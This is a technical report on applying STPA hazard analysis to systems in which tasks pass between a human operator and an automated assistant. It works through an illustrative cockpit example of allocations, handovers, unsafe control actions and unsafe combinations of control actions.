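# Hazard analysis for systems in which tasks pass between a human operator and an automated assistant during operation

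## Background: hazard analysis as a control problem, and why changing roles make it harder

A hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could kill or injure people, or destroy something else of value. Engineers do it while they can still change the design, and they turn their findings into requirements for what the system must do and must never do. This is routine work for aircraft and reactors. It gets harder when the division of labour between the human operator and the machine changes while the system runs. A cockpit assistant may take over route planning while the pilot deals with a fault, then hand the planning back ten minutes later. A driving system may return control to a driver who was reading. The analyst then has to examine all the divisions of work that can arise and the transitions between them.

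System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for systems in which both software and people make decisions. It is based on a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put forward in 2004. In the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked aircraft or a failed mission. They define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. For example, engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind and probably cannot move the nearby city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard.

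The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines "hazard" more broadly in its own rules, as any condition or object that could contribute to an accident. ICAO's *STPA* (2024), a guidance document, gives both definitions. A worn brake is a hazard by ICAO's definition but only a possible cause of one in STPA. The handbook warns beginners not to confuse hazards with their causes, because an analyst who starts from broken parts tends to miss dangers that don't involve a broken part.

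### Safety as control

STPA describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person or a machine, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on and off and receives the room temperature as feedback. Every controller also has a process model, which is its internal picture of the process, the surroundings and the other controllers. In software this is a set of stored values, and in a person it is usually called a mental model. The controller uses its process model to choose actions, so it can choose the wrong action when the model is wrong. If the thermostat's sensor is in sunlight, the thermostat registers the room as warmer than it is and leaves the heating off, so the house stays cold even though the sensor, switch and boiler all work.

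Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats an accident as a case of inadequate control, in which the controllers did not keep the system within its safety constraints. Older techniques, such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees, look for failures and the chains of events that link them to a loss. STAMP includes those causes, since a broken part can lead to inadequate control, but it also covers accidents in which every component did what its designers had specified.

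One example from Leveson and Thomas is the Mars Polar Lander, which had sensors in its legs to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines at once. The sensors also produced false touchdown signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The developers had started the software early to spread the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It treated the false signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved normally and the software had met its requirements.

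The second case, a Tupolev landing in Moscow in 2012, is closer to the subject of changing roles because the crew misjudged what an automatic function would do and the function failed to detect the landing. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so the software blocks them until it registers a landing. During a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as they always had, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The reversers stayed locked, so the power drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

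The method's own developers chose these cases to make a point, so the cases show that such accidents happen but not how common they are. A defender of the older methods could also answer that a missing requirement is itself a failure, of the design process if not of a part. This is partly a disagreement about the word "failure". The practical concern is that an analyst who goes through the parts one by one could plausibly have missed the leg signals or the crew's expectation.

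### The four steps of STPA

The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis by listing the losses and then the hazards, seldom more than about ten. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must keep minimum separation".

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, their actions and their feedback. Controllers with more authority are placed higher, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. In the handbook's worked example, a wheel braking system, the flight crew is at the top, the brake control unit is below it, and the brakes are at the bottom. The unit has an Autobrake function that applies the brakes automatically after landing once the crew has armed it. The crew can also bypass the unit and brake manually. An arrow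 in the diagram shows only that a channel exists, not that commands are obeyed or feedback is accurate. The analyst uses each controller's duties to work out what feedback it needs. For example, a unit that must release the brakes in a skid needs the wheel speeds to detect skids.

In the third step, the analyst looks for the contexts in which each control action would lead to a hazard. The result is a list of unsafe control actions (UCAs). There are four types of UCA, and the braking system has an example of each.

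| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not provide the action | Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it | Autobrake must brake during the landing roll when armed |
| The controller provides the action | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | Autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff |
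| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Autobrake starts to brake too long after touchdown | Autobrake must brake within a set time after touchdown |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Autobrake must keep braking until taxi speed |

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. Finer cases, such as braking too weakly or on one side only, count as providing an unsafe action. An analysis can still be incomplete, because the analyst has to think of the contexts in which each action is unsafe. Whether braking is safe, for example, depends on when it happens. Leveson and Thomas also insist that the context should describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes them to be, because a wrong belief is a cause, and causes belong to the next step. A UCA stays on the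 list even if there is a backup. The crew could brake by hand if Autobrake did nothing, but STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the crew brakes too late.

The fourth step identifies loss scenarios, which explain how each danger could come about. Some scenarios explain why an unsafe action occurs. For example, the measured wheel speed may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working. The brake unit's process model then represents the aircraft as stopped, so the unit does not brake. In other scenarios, the action is correct but has no effect or the wrong effect. For example, the unit may send the brake command, but a wiring error keeps it from reaching the actuator. Engineers use the scenarios to derive further requirements, design changes and tests.

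STPA does not estimate the probability of an accident. ICAO says it is not a rigid framework for assessing or quantifying risk, and recommends it more for long-term work by teams than for quick decisions during operations.

### Who does what, and when that changes

Designers have long called the division of work between people and machines function allocation. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, reviewed 123 sources for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which expects the next generation of reactors to be highly automated. The classic tool, a list Paul Fitts published in 1951, assigns improvisation, judgement and inductive reasoning to humans, and fast response, repetition and computation to machines. Dickerson and colleagues doubt that the list still has a role, now that machines rival people at some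 tasks that once looked uniquely human. When either could do a task, the better choice may depend on conditions at the time, so a one-time split between human and machine tasks no longer fits.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines the level of automation as the amount of control or authority an AI system has over a given task. At a low level, the system might give advice that the operator can ignore, and at a high level it might act without requesting approval. The level can, in principle, change over time.

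Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, distinguish three kinds of automation. Under static automation, the division of work stays as the designers set it, as with an ordinary autopilot. Under adaptable automation, the human changes the division, as when a pilot raises the level of automation for a busy phase of flight. Under adaptive automation, the machine changes it, for example because its sensors indicate that the pilot is overloaded. The boundaries between these categories can be unclear, since a pilot may switch even a static autopilot on or off, and for a hazard analyst this is already a change in who is flying. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, found that researchers use these terms inconsistently.

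In this report, the allocation is who holds each function at a given moment: the operator, the assistant (the automated controller) or both. A reallocation, or handover, is a change of allocation during operation, including the time it takes. The allocator is the person, rule or algorithm that decides on the change. Saghafian and colleagues list four common triggers for a machine allocator: a critical event, a change in the operator's physiological signals, a drop in performance and a malfunction. In one system that Dickerson and colleagues describe, a robot takes on more of an assembly job when its human partner slows down or makes too many errors, and gives the work back when the partner recovers.

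### What adaptive automation gains and costs

The usual argument for changing roles during operation is that it keeps the operator from being overloaded or bored. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, tested this argument with a meta-analysis of 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025, each of which compared changing automation with fixed automation or manual control. Measured by Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, the improvements were about 0.50 for workload, 0.35 for task performance, 0.40 for trust and 0.30 for safety. The confidence interval for safety ran from 0.05 to 0.55, so the true effect could be close to zero.

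The safety figure also needs care because laboratory studies rarely yield accident rates, so Johnson had to rely on proxies such as situation awareness (how well operators grasp what is going on) and recovery after the automation fails. Her "adaptive" group also includes systems in which the user starts the change, so we cannot tell from the pooled numbers whether the person or the machine is better at allocating tasks. The drawbacks she reports are mode confusion, in which the operator is mistaken about what the automation is doing, and over-reliance, in which the operator may not step in when it matters because they expect the machine to. Loss of manual skill is another concern, but none of the 35 studies measured it over the long term.

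The evidence is mixed on whether the human or the machine should allocate tasks. Saghafian and colleagues examined 14 empirical studies and found that overall performance tended to be better when the machine decided, while situation awareness and trust tended to be higher when the human did. However, they also cite a 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun in which direct comparisons favoured human allocation on performance as well. They point out that most experiments cover normal operation and not breakdowns, and this gap matters more for hazard analysis than the mixed results. Tests in aviation are also scarce. Of the 133 articles that Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues retained for full review, only 13 had used adaptive automation.

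Adjusting automated help to an operator's mental load can have uneven results. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a guidance system that uses a language model to make this adjustment for pilots doing preflight tasks in a simulated Black Hawk helicopter. The paper reports that pilots' memory load was in the best range more often with the system than with an ordinary checklist or randomly varied guidance. For perceptual load, however, the random guidance did better than the system and the checklist. There were also signs that the pilots had become complacent.

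In the other experiment, reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 US Army aviators work through four sessions of a computer test that combines several flight-like tasks. In some sessions the automation took over a task only if the aviator chose to let it, and in others it took over regardless. Voluntary handovers preserved the aviators' understanding of the situation much better, and trust was better too. A display that explained the automation's state and reasons raised workload, and understanding was better without it. Johnson had named transparency as a condition of success, based on literature up to August 2025, three months before this result came out. One experiment on a desktop task with 24 people does not overturn a meta-analysis, but it does count against treating more explanation as a safe default. The finding about handovers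 is more useful to a hazard analyst, because how control changed hands altered what the operators understood even though the people and tasks stayed the same.

### Why one control diagram is not enough

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A pilot and a cockpit assistant fly an aircraft together, and each can perform two functions, changing the route and starting the descent. At any moment the pilot, the assistant or both may hold each function, so there are nine possible allocations (three for the route times three for the descent). The losses to prevent are death or injury and damage to the aircraft. The hazards are that the aircraft comes too close to other traffic or to terrain.

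Designs of this kind exist, at least in development. HAIKU, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, included an assistant to help airline pilots change their route around bad weather, or choose another airport when they cannot use the planned one. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes the work, which involved Embraer, Thales and two French research groups. The team drew the system boundary around the pilot and the assistant together, whereas a more conventional design would treat the pilot as a fixed interface. This left the division of roles open, and they compared different divisions in simulations with people in the loop. In parallel, they used STPA to model how pilot and assistant work together and to identify hazardous scenarios. They hypothesised that STPA would support the design and later supply base material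 for certification. When they wrote, the project was only halfway through, and they had yet to finish the STPA or evaluate how well the approach worked.

Suppose, in the illustrative cockpit, that air traffic control has told the aircraft to leave its cruising level before a given point, because another aircraft will cross there at the same level. The aircraft approaches the point and the pilot does nothing. If the assistant is responsible for the descent, the pilot's inaction is correct. If the pilot is responsible, the same inaction is an unsafe control action of the first type, and the two aircraft converge. If both are responsible, doing nothing is safe for one only as long as the other acts, and each may be waiting for the other.

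An action, like an omission, can be safe or hazardous depending on who is responsible for related tasks. For example, the assistant may start the descent at the point that suits the planned route. If it is also responsible for the route, it has planned the two together, and they match. If the pilot is responsible for the route, the pilot may have just agreed by radio to a detour over higher ground and not yet entered it. The assistant has no feedback about the detour, so the same command now takes the aircraft down towards terrain.

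Standard STPA can express these dangers but gives analysts little help in finding them. The handbook allows any relevant condition in the context of an unsafe control action, including the state of a controller, so an analyst could write "the pilot does not start the descent when the pilot holds the descent". Leveson and Thomas also discuss two controllers acting on one process in parallel, and warn of diffuse responsibility and of wrong assumptions about what the other is doing. But in the third step the analyst goes through the actions of one controller at a time, using a diagram in which the lines of control are fixed, and no part of the procedure has the analyst go through all nine allocations. STPA-Teaming, an extension for controllers who share their work, is meant to fill this gap, and dos Reis and colleagues planned to build on the research behind it.

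Handovers also make the analysis harder. In principle, the illustrative cockpit can pass from any of its nine allocations to any of the other eight, which makes 72 different changes, though a sensible design would forbid many of them. A change can be dangerous even when the allocations before and after it are both safe. Suppose the assistant is responsible for the descent and returns it to the pilot shortly before the descent is due. The assistant shows a message and stops managing the descent at once, but the pilot is on the radio and reads the message twenty seconds later. Diagrams of the cockpit before and after the handover would both show a controller for the descent, but there is none during those twenty seconds, and the aircraft may pass the point where it should have begun descending.

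## Describing the possible divisions of work and drawing the control structure

The first step of STPA changes little when the pilot and the assistant can exchange roles. Death, injury and damage to the aircraft are losses whoever is flying. The hazards of the illustrative cockpit (the aircraft comes too close to other traffic or to terrain) are states of the aircraft, so they apply in every allocation. The analyst only has to word them without mentioning a controller. "The pilot fails to descend in time" describes a cause, and it no longer applies once the assistant has taken over the descent. Most of the extra work comes in the second step, because the analyst has to list who could control each task before drawing the control structure.

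### An inventory of what can move

The inventory begins with the functions. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers must know the aircraft's functions before they can begin a safety assessment, and that the functions depend on how machine and pilot will work together. This is somewhat circular. In *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures*, Poh (2025) avoids the problem by running an initial STPA on the whole system, using the results to work out what control the system needs, and only then assigning that control to particular people and machines.

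How finely the analyst divides the functions also matters. Some of the aircraft that Neogi and colleagues discuss are hard to control as they slow and shift from wing lift to rotor lift, so engineers have proposed an automated hover mode. The automation might engage by itself below a certain groundspeed, set only the rate of deceleration, or bring the aircraft all the way to the hover point. Each version leaves the pilot with different tasks, so "hover" is too coarse an entry. An entry is usable if the analyst can name who holds the function without having to specify which part is meant.

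The next step is to list the possible holders of each function, with separate columns for authority and responsibility. Neogi and colleagues describe a mismatch that grows more common as machines take over functions, in which one party has the authority to act while another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has to monitor the other, which is an additional task. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, whose work the NASA paper summarises, simulated a day of drone deliveries with five vehicles and 60 flights, and gave one vehicle a battery too degraded to complete its flight. None of the forms of monitoring they tried detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked, and monitoring added to the workload. So if the assistant may start the descent but the pilot is responsible for it, "monitor the descent" belongs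 on the list of functions, with its own feedback.

The third entry is what triggers a move. The analyst can start with Saghafian and colleagues' four triggers. *Flip-Team* (2026), a mathematical treatment of switching control between a human and a machine, also mentions schemes that respond to communication delays or levels of trust. A trigger can also be a calculation. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes strategies that weigh the quality of a decision against delay and coordination overhead. For such a trigger, the analyst should list the calculation's inputs, because each needs a source of feedback and could be wrong.

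The same paper suggests that such strategies could govern when a software agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorisation or returns control. This complicates what it means to hold a function, because an assistant may have to ask before it acts. In the illustrative cockpit, a controller holds a function if it may act without asking and the others rely on it to do so.

The fourth entry is who may order a move and who may refuse it. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) separates authority that a team allocates while it works from fixed limits on authority, and it leaves the human the power to override the robot or shut it down. For each move, the analyst should record who may request it, who has to agree, and what happens if nobody answers, which is easy to forget. Suppose the illustrative assistant asks to give the descent back while the pilot is on the radio. If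 silence counts as consent, the pilot acquires the function without noticing, and if it counts as refusal, the assistant keeps a function that it may no longer be able to perform.

The inventory ends with the forbidden allocations. Poh identifies such rules, called assignment constraints, before creating any candidate architectures. The analyst should note how the design enforces each rule, because an interlock that makes an allocation impossible is much stronger than a prohibition in the operating manual.

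### Seven dimensions and nine dynamics

An analyst who writes the inventory from scratch tends to leave out unfamiliar relationships. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) provide something closer to a checklist in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*. They studied how human teams divide and exchange work, because designers are now trying to copy this in machines, and described it in the vocabulary of STAMP.

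Seven dimensions describe the structure of an interaction between controllers. The controllers may be humans, machines or a mixture. One may supervise another, or they may be peers. Their intentions may be cooperative, adversarial or mixed. Links may connect all of them, some or none. They may exchange information by sending messages or by watching each other, or exchange none and rely on prediction. Their roles may be prescribed, changing or improvised. Their designers may have developed them together, or they may first interact in the field.

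In the example, a human pilot and an automated assistant cooperate in changing roles, and the same company designed the assistant and the cockpit. Information exchange is the dimension of concern because the assistant receives what the pilot enters but not what the pilot agrees to by radio. Its information about the pilot's intentions therefore becomes less accurate when air traffic control is changing the plan.

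The nine dynamics describe what goes on between the controllers. Kopeikin and colleagues draw each one as a small diagram of controllers and processes. In words, they come to roughly this:

| Dynamic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their process models consistent with one another |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers adjust to each other over a direct link, and neither commands the other |
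| Mutually closing control loops | One controller supplies part of another's loop, for example by reading out the altitude while the other flies |
| Shared authority | Two or more controllers may give the same control action |
| Transfer of authority | Authority over an action passes from one controller to another |
| Dynamic authority | The range of things a controller may do grows or shrinks during operation |
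| Dynamic hierarchy | Controllers change rank, so one that took commands may start to give them |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers or processes join or leave |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear |

Four of these matter most when roles change. One is shared authority, which arises in the example cockpit when the pilot and the assistant both control the route. The pilot enters a detour north around a storm, and a moment later the assistant replaces it with one to the south. Both detours avoid the storm, but the pilot still expects the aircraft to turn north.

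Transfer of authority is the ordinary handover, as when the assistant returns the descent to the pilot. Dynamic authority is similar, but an analyst who looks only for explicit handovers will miss it. Suppose the assistant may start a descent by itself at cruising altitude but may only propose one below a certain height. When the aircraft descends past that height, the assistant's authority shrinks and the pilot in effect acquires a function, although neither has handed anything over and no message has appeared.

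Dynamic hierarchy would occur if the assistant could overrule the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. The pilot would command the assistant for most of the flight, but the assistant would have authority over the pilot during the escape manoeuvre. The control structure places the controller with more authority higher on the page, so a diagram with the pilot above the assistant would be wrong until the pilot regained command.

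### How common these dynamics are

Kopeikin and colleagues applied the framework to 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems, recording where each one falls on the seven dimensions and which of the nine dynamics it has. Some of the systems were in service, such as drone light shows and automatic ground-collision avoidance. Others were concepts or prototypes, such as drone swarms and a ground station that would assist a lone pilot. They found examples of all nine dynamics. Systems not yet in service tended to have more dynamics per interaction than systems in service.

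The researchers warn that the numbers do not represent aerospace systems in general. Neogi and colleagues explain that the MIT team found most of the systems while reviewing the literature on teaming. That literature presumably favours designs that resemble teams. The comparison between systems in service and systems on paper has a further weakness, because a concept paper can describe fluid cooperation that engineers later simplify or drop. The finding that designers intend to build all nine still holds, because it requires only one genuine example of each, and it justifies putting all nine on a checklist. The study does not show which of them an analyst should expect most often.

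### Three ways to draw the structure

The simplest approach is to draw a separate control structure for each allocation. Each one is an ordinary STPA diagram that a reviewer can read without special training, and it clearly shows what feedback each holder needs. Poh's thesis does something similar for air traffic management, with a control structure for each of several ways to keep aircraft apart. However, Poh's designer picks one option before the system enters service, whereas the illustrative cockpit would switch between its options in flight. Nine separate diagrams would not show these transitions. They would also be tedious to maintain, because adding a sensor may mean correcting all nine.

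Analysts can save effort by drawing only the main allocation, but the handover may then get little attention. *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, by Yang, Di and colleagues, presents one control structure for a highway driving system at level 3 of the car industry's automation scale, where the system drives and watches the road but the user has to be ready to take over. It divides the automated system into a strategic controller that sets the goal of the trip, a tactical one that decides on manoeuvres, and an operational one that follows the chosen path. The strategic controller may suggest that the user take back control, but the paper concentrates on the tactical controller and treats hazards at the strategic level as out of scope. The ten unsafe control actions it lists all concern the system's steering and speed, and nothing in the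 published results deals with the return of control. A full analysis might cover it, since the list is only partial and the paper is mainly about the diagram.

A second approach is to put every possible link into one general diagram. Kopeikin and colleagues sketch a version in which a human and two automated controllers act on a shared process. The controllers can also command, message and observe one another, and each has a model of its collaborators as well as of the process. The researchers mark where each of the nine dynamics would appear on the diagram. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* builds this into the hazard analysis so that analysts consider the dynamics explicitly.

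The general diagram is good for finding missing links and conflicting commands. For the illustrative cockpit, the analyst would draw the pilot, the assistant and air traffic control, go through each pair, and notice that nothing connects the radio to the assistant. Commands conflicted over Überlingen in 2002, when an air traffic controller told a crew to descend while the collision-avoidance system on board told them to climb. The crew descended and hit another aircraft, and 71 people died. Poh uses a control structure to show this conflict, which is visible only because the controller and the on-board system appear in the same diagram.

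The general diagram looks the same in every allocation. It shows an arrow from the assistant to the descent whether the assistant controls the descent, has just handed it back or was never allowed to have it, so the analyst cannot tell a legitimate command from an intrusion. The diagram also becomes crowded quickly, and the list of combined actions to check grows just as fast. Two years after Kopeikin and colleagues presented their sketch, Neogi and colleagues wrote that a template for a general structure would greatly help analysts find scenarios, which suggests that the sketch had not yet become a routine tool.

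The third approach is to draw the allocator as a controller in its own right. The process it controls is the allocation. Its actions are to give, take, offer or return a function, and its feedback is whatever indicates that a move is due and that it has worked. STAMP allows this because control structures can be nested, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes.

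Suppose a software rule in the illustrative cockpit returns the descent to the pilot once the pilot's workload drops. If the analyst draws the rule as a controller, they have to specify what feedback it gets about the workload and what feedback shows that the pilot has read the message. The second kind of feedback was missing in the twenty-second gap described earlier. A diagram of either allocation alone can't show this, because it has no box for the rule that should receive the feedback. If the pilot is the allocator, the pilot appears in the diagram twice, once flying and once deciding who flies. Drawing both roles is useful because a pilot too busy to fly well may also be too busy to delegate well.

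Drawing the allocator adds a layer to the diagram, and that layer can get complicated. If the pilot can take functions and a rule can also move them, there are two allocators, and somebody has to decide which one prevails. The extra layer also doesn't show what the pilot and assistant do within a given allocation, so the rest of the diagram is still needed.

For a system as small as the illustrative cockpit, one general diagram with a table beside it probably gives the most benefit for the effort. The diagram shows the allocator above the pilot and the assistant, and the table lists which arrows are active in each allocation. If the diagram gets too crowded to reason about, the analyst can redraw a single allocation separately.

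### Starting from the task of driving

*Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, Monkhouse's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of York, begins with the task, whereas all three drawings begin with the controllers. Her vehicle model merges three earlier models and comes with a list of behavioural competencies, which are what somebody or something must be able to do for a car to be driven safely. The list has three levels. Strategic competencies concern the whole trip, manoeuvring competencies what the car does in traffic, and control competencies its immediate motion. There are also competencies for before and after the drive.

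To analyse a driving feature, Monkhouse selects the competencies it involves, records whether the driver or the vehicle is responsible for each, and draws the control structure for the STPA. Monkhouse separates the driving task into three levels, and the driver and the vehicle can divide the work at any of them. Yang and colleagues use almost the same three levels, but as controllers inside the machine.

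Describing the possible divisions of work is a good way to catch functions that nobody would think to list as shared. Monkhouse points out that anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control, which drivers have had for decades, already override the driver's braking when the car becomes unstable. So even a car most people would call manual has a function that passes from the driver to the car in an emergency, at the level of control where the driver is least likely to notice.

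Monkhouse also repeated the analysis at rising levels of automation. She covered driver assistance, partial automation and conditional automation (where the user must be ready to take over) herself, and worked with engineers from Oxbotica on a highly automated vehicle. Such a series shows which responsibilities the driver gives up at each level. But like separate diagrams, separate analyses can miss the change from one level to another, which may happen during a single trip. For an automatic lane-keeping system, Monkhouse dealt with this by analysing the transfer of control as a separate item, alongside the target path and target speed.

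Monkhouse describes the result as a proof of concept that practitioners still need to test in product development. It also depends on a good list of competencies, because any competency missing from the list would be missing from every allocation. Monkhouse has written out the list for driving, a familiar task, but an analyst of the illustrative cockpit would have to find or write an equivalent for flying.

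### Counting the allocations and pruning them

The nine allocations of the illustrative cockpit allow 72 ordered changes. Half of these move one function, and the other half move both at once. With n functions, each held by the pilot, the assistant or both, there are 3ⁿ allocations and 3ⁿ(3ⁿ − 1) changes. Five functions would give 243 allocations and 58,806 changes, too many to examine by hand, so the designers need rules that forbid most of them.

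| Illustrative design rules, added one after another | Allocations left | Changes left |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 9 | 72 |
| Pilot and assistant never both hold the descent | 6 | 30 |
| The assistant does not hold the descent while the pilot alone holds the route | 5 | 20 |
| Only one function moves at a time | 5 | 12 |
| Exception: the pilot may take sole control of both functions at once | 5 | 14 |

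The second rule prevents the case in which the assistant descends towards terrain because it has no feedback about the pilot's detour. The exception in the last row is needed because the second and third rules together could block a pilot who urgently wants to take both functions back from the assistant. With only one function moving at a time, the pilot would have to take the descent first and then the route. Taking the route first would create the forbidden allocation, so the system would have to refuse the command when the pilot most wants control. The exception prevents this by adding two changes to the list.

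Some designs rule out many more allocations. *Flip-Team* applies to systems in which exactly one party has control at any instant. Under that rule, the illustrative cockpit would have only four allocations and twelve changes. The rule is an assumption in a mathematical model, but in a cockpit some mechanism has to enforce it. It excludes both parties having control, which designers may want to allow, and neither having control, which no designer wants but which can still happen.

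The count of nine also omits this second condition, because the list of possible holders did not include "nobody". If the analyst adds it, each function has four possible values, which makes 16 allocations and 240 ordered changes. Seven of the 16 leave at least one function with no holder. If the model excludes these seven, the return of the descent to the pilot is a single step from one safe allocation to another, and the model omits the twenty seconds in which nobody was managing the descent. Including them splits the handover into two steps, from the assistant to nobody and from nobody to the pilot, so the analyst can ask how long the middle state may last and what would end it.

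The analyst needs to check only whether each of the 14 permitted changes, out of the 240, could pass through one of the seven gaps or get stuck there. Six of the 14 transfer the descent, so the analyst can start with those.

Allocations that the rules forbid need similar treatment unless an interlock makes them physically impossible. Suppose the assistant holds both functions, and the pilot accepts a detour that air traffic control offers by radio. The pilot is now in practice deciding the route while the assistant still holds the descent function. The second rule was meant to exclude this allocation, and the cockpit display would still show the assistant holding both functions.

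## Finding unsafe actions when more than one controller can act

After drawing the control structure, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which is the third step of STPA. The standard procedure handles changing roles fairly well, as long as the context of each statement specifies which controller has which task. It works less well when the danger comes from what two controllers do together. For those cases, STPA-Teaming, an extension Kopeikin developed at MIT, adds a search through combinations of actions.

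### Writing the allocation into the context

An unsafe control action has four parts: a controller, a type, an action and a context. The analyst can read the controller and the action off the diagram, and there are only four types, so the context is the hard part. In his thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) judged that analysts had so far applied STPA ad hoc, and he set out a systematic procedure five years before he and Leveson published the handbook.

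Thomas breaks the context into variables from the controller's process model, gives each variable a short list of values, and combines the values into a table where each row is one possible context. The analyst then goes through the table twice, first to find contexts where providing the action is hazardous and then to find those where withholding it is. One of his examples is a simple controller for train doors. Opening the doors is hazardous while the train is moving, and keeping them shut can be hazardous when the train has stopped and there is an emergency on board. *An STPA Primer* (2013), a teaching text, includes a chapter on formal tools of this kind.

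For the illustrative cockpit, the analyst adds a variable for who holds the descent. Suppose again that the aircraft has to leave its cruising level before the point where another aircraft will cross. This is the part of the table that deals with the pilot not starting the descent:

| Who holds the descent | Is the pilot's inaction hazardous? (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| The pilot | Yes |
| The assistant | No, but the assistant's inaction would be, and it goes in the assistant's table |
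| Both | Only if the assistant does nothing either |
| Nobody | Yes, although nobody expects the pilot to act |

Ordinary statements therefore handle three of the four allocations, and the analyst derives constraints from them as usual.

The tables get long. Four possible holders and three yes-or-no variables (whether the descent is due, whether the ground below is low enough and whether the next level is free of traffic) give 32 contexts. The analyst considers each of the cockpit's four pairs of controller and action twice, which makes 256 judgements if all the tables are equally long. Thomas spends a chapter on keeping such tables manageable. An analyst can begin with broad variables and refine them later, merge rows that differ only in an irrelevant variable, or write rules that each fill in many rows. For example, the rule "Starting the descent is hazardous whenever the ground below is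 too high" settles 16 of the 32 contexts for that action.

Checking each context twice, once for whether taking an action is hazardous and once for whether not taking it is, also reveals contexts in which both are hazardous. For example, if a descent is due but the ground below is too high, both starting and not starting the descent are hazardous. Avoiding the hazard requires changing the route, which may be a different controller's responsibility.

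*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) also uses a separate context table for each control action. It adds entries for "too early" and "too late" where timing matters, and for "applied too long" and "stopped too soon" where the action is continuous. Its tool, PASTA, is an extension to a common code editor. The analyst describes the components and their relationships in a small purpose-built language, and PASTA draws them.

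### What a single-controller statement leaves out

Plain statements work best when the roles are fixed. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) analyses a group of drones for which software draws up plans and a human operator approves or denies them. The operator can go wrong by not approving a plan that meets the objectives, approving one that does not, or approving a plan so late that it is no longer good. The fourth type of unsafe action does not apply because approval is a single command with no duration. Since only the operator can approve a plan, each statement makes sense without mentioning what anyone else does.

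The interaction between controllers matters even in this system. Standard STPA can find the problems it causes, though here it did so only in the fourth step. In one scenario, approval is late because the software revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. The analysis also raised the question of who must make sure that a plan is still appropriate between approval and execution. If nobody has to, there is a gap in responsibility.

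The "both" row of the cockpit table is harder to analyse. The table uses who holds the descent to indicate what the other controller will do, but this does not work when both hold it. The analyst can solve the problem, within the rules of the *STPA Handbook*, by adding the assistant's behaviour to the pilot's context: "the pilot does not start the descent when it is due and the assistant does not start it either".

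The statement causes a problem when the analyst turns it into a constraint. The assistant's table will contain the same statement with the roles reversed, so the two resulting constraints will say that each controller must start the descent if the other does not. If the designers build exactly that, each controller waits to see what the other does, and both may stop waiting and start the descent at the same moment. The cockpit needs a constraint on the two controllers together, for instance that exactly one of them starts the descent before the point. An analyst is much more likely to write that constraint if the hazard is already stated in terms of both controllers.

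Established practice in aviation separates the controllers further. Under the industry standard ARP4761A, as Neogi and colleagues describe it, analysts write down how they expect the crew to respond to each failure, and a separate human factors team does the work that supports those descriptions. The process implicitly assumes that the aircraft is the pilot's tool, so an assistant that may start a descent by itself would fit awkwardly into it.

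### Combinations of acting and not acting

Kopeikin and colleagues call a joint statement of this kind an unsafe combination of control actions (UCCA). They write c₁ and c₂ for the controllers, u₁ and u₂ for the actions, and ¬u for an action a controller does not provide. In the illustrative cockpit, c₁ is the pilot, c₂ is the assistant, u₁ is changing the route and u₂ is starting the descent. In one combination, c₁ provides neither u₁ nor u₂, and c₂ provides u₂ but not u₁. The analyst completes the UCCA by adding the context in which the combination is unsafe and the hazard it leads to.

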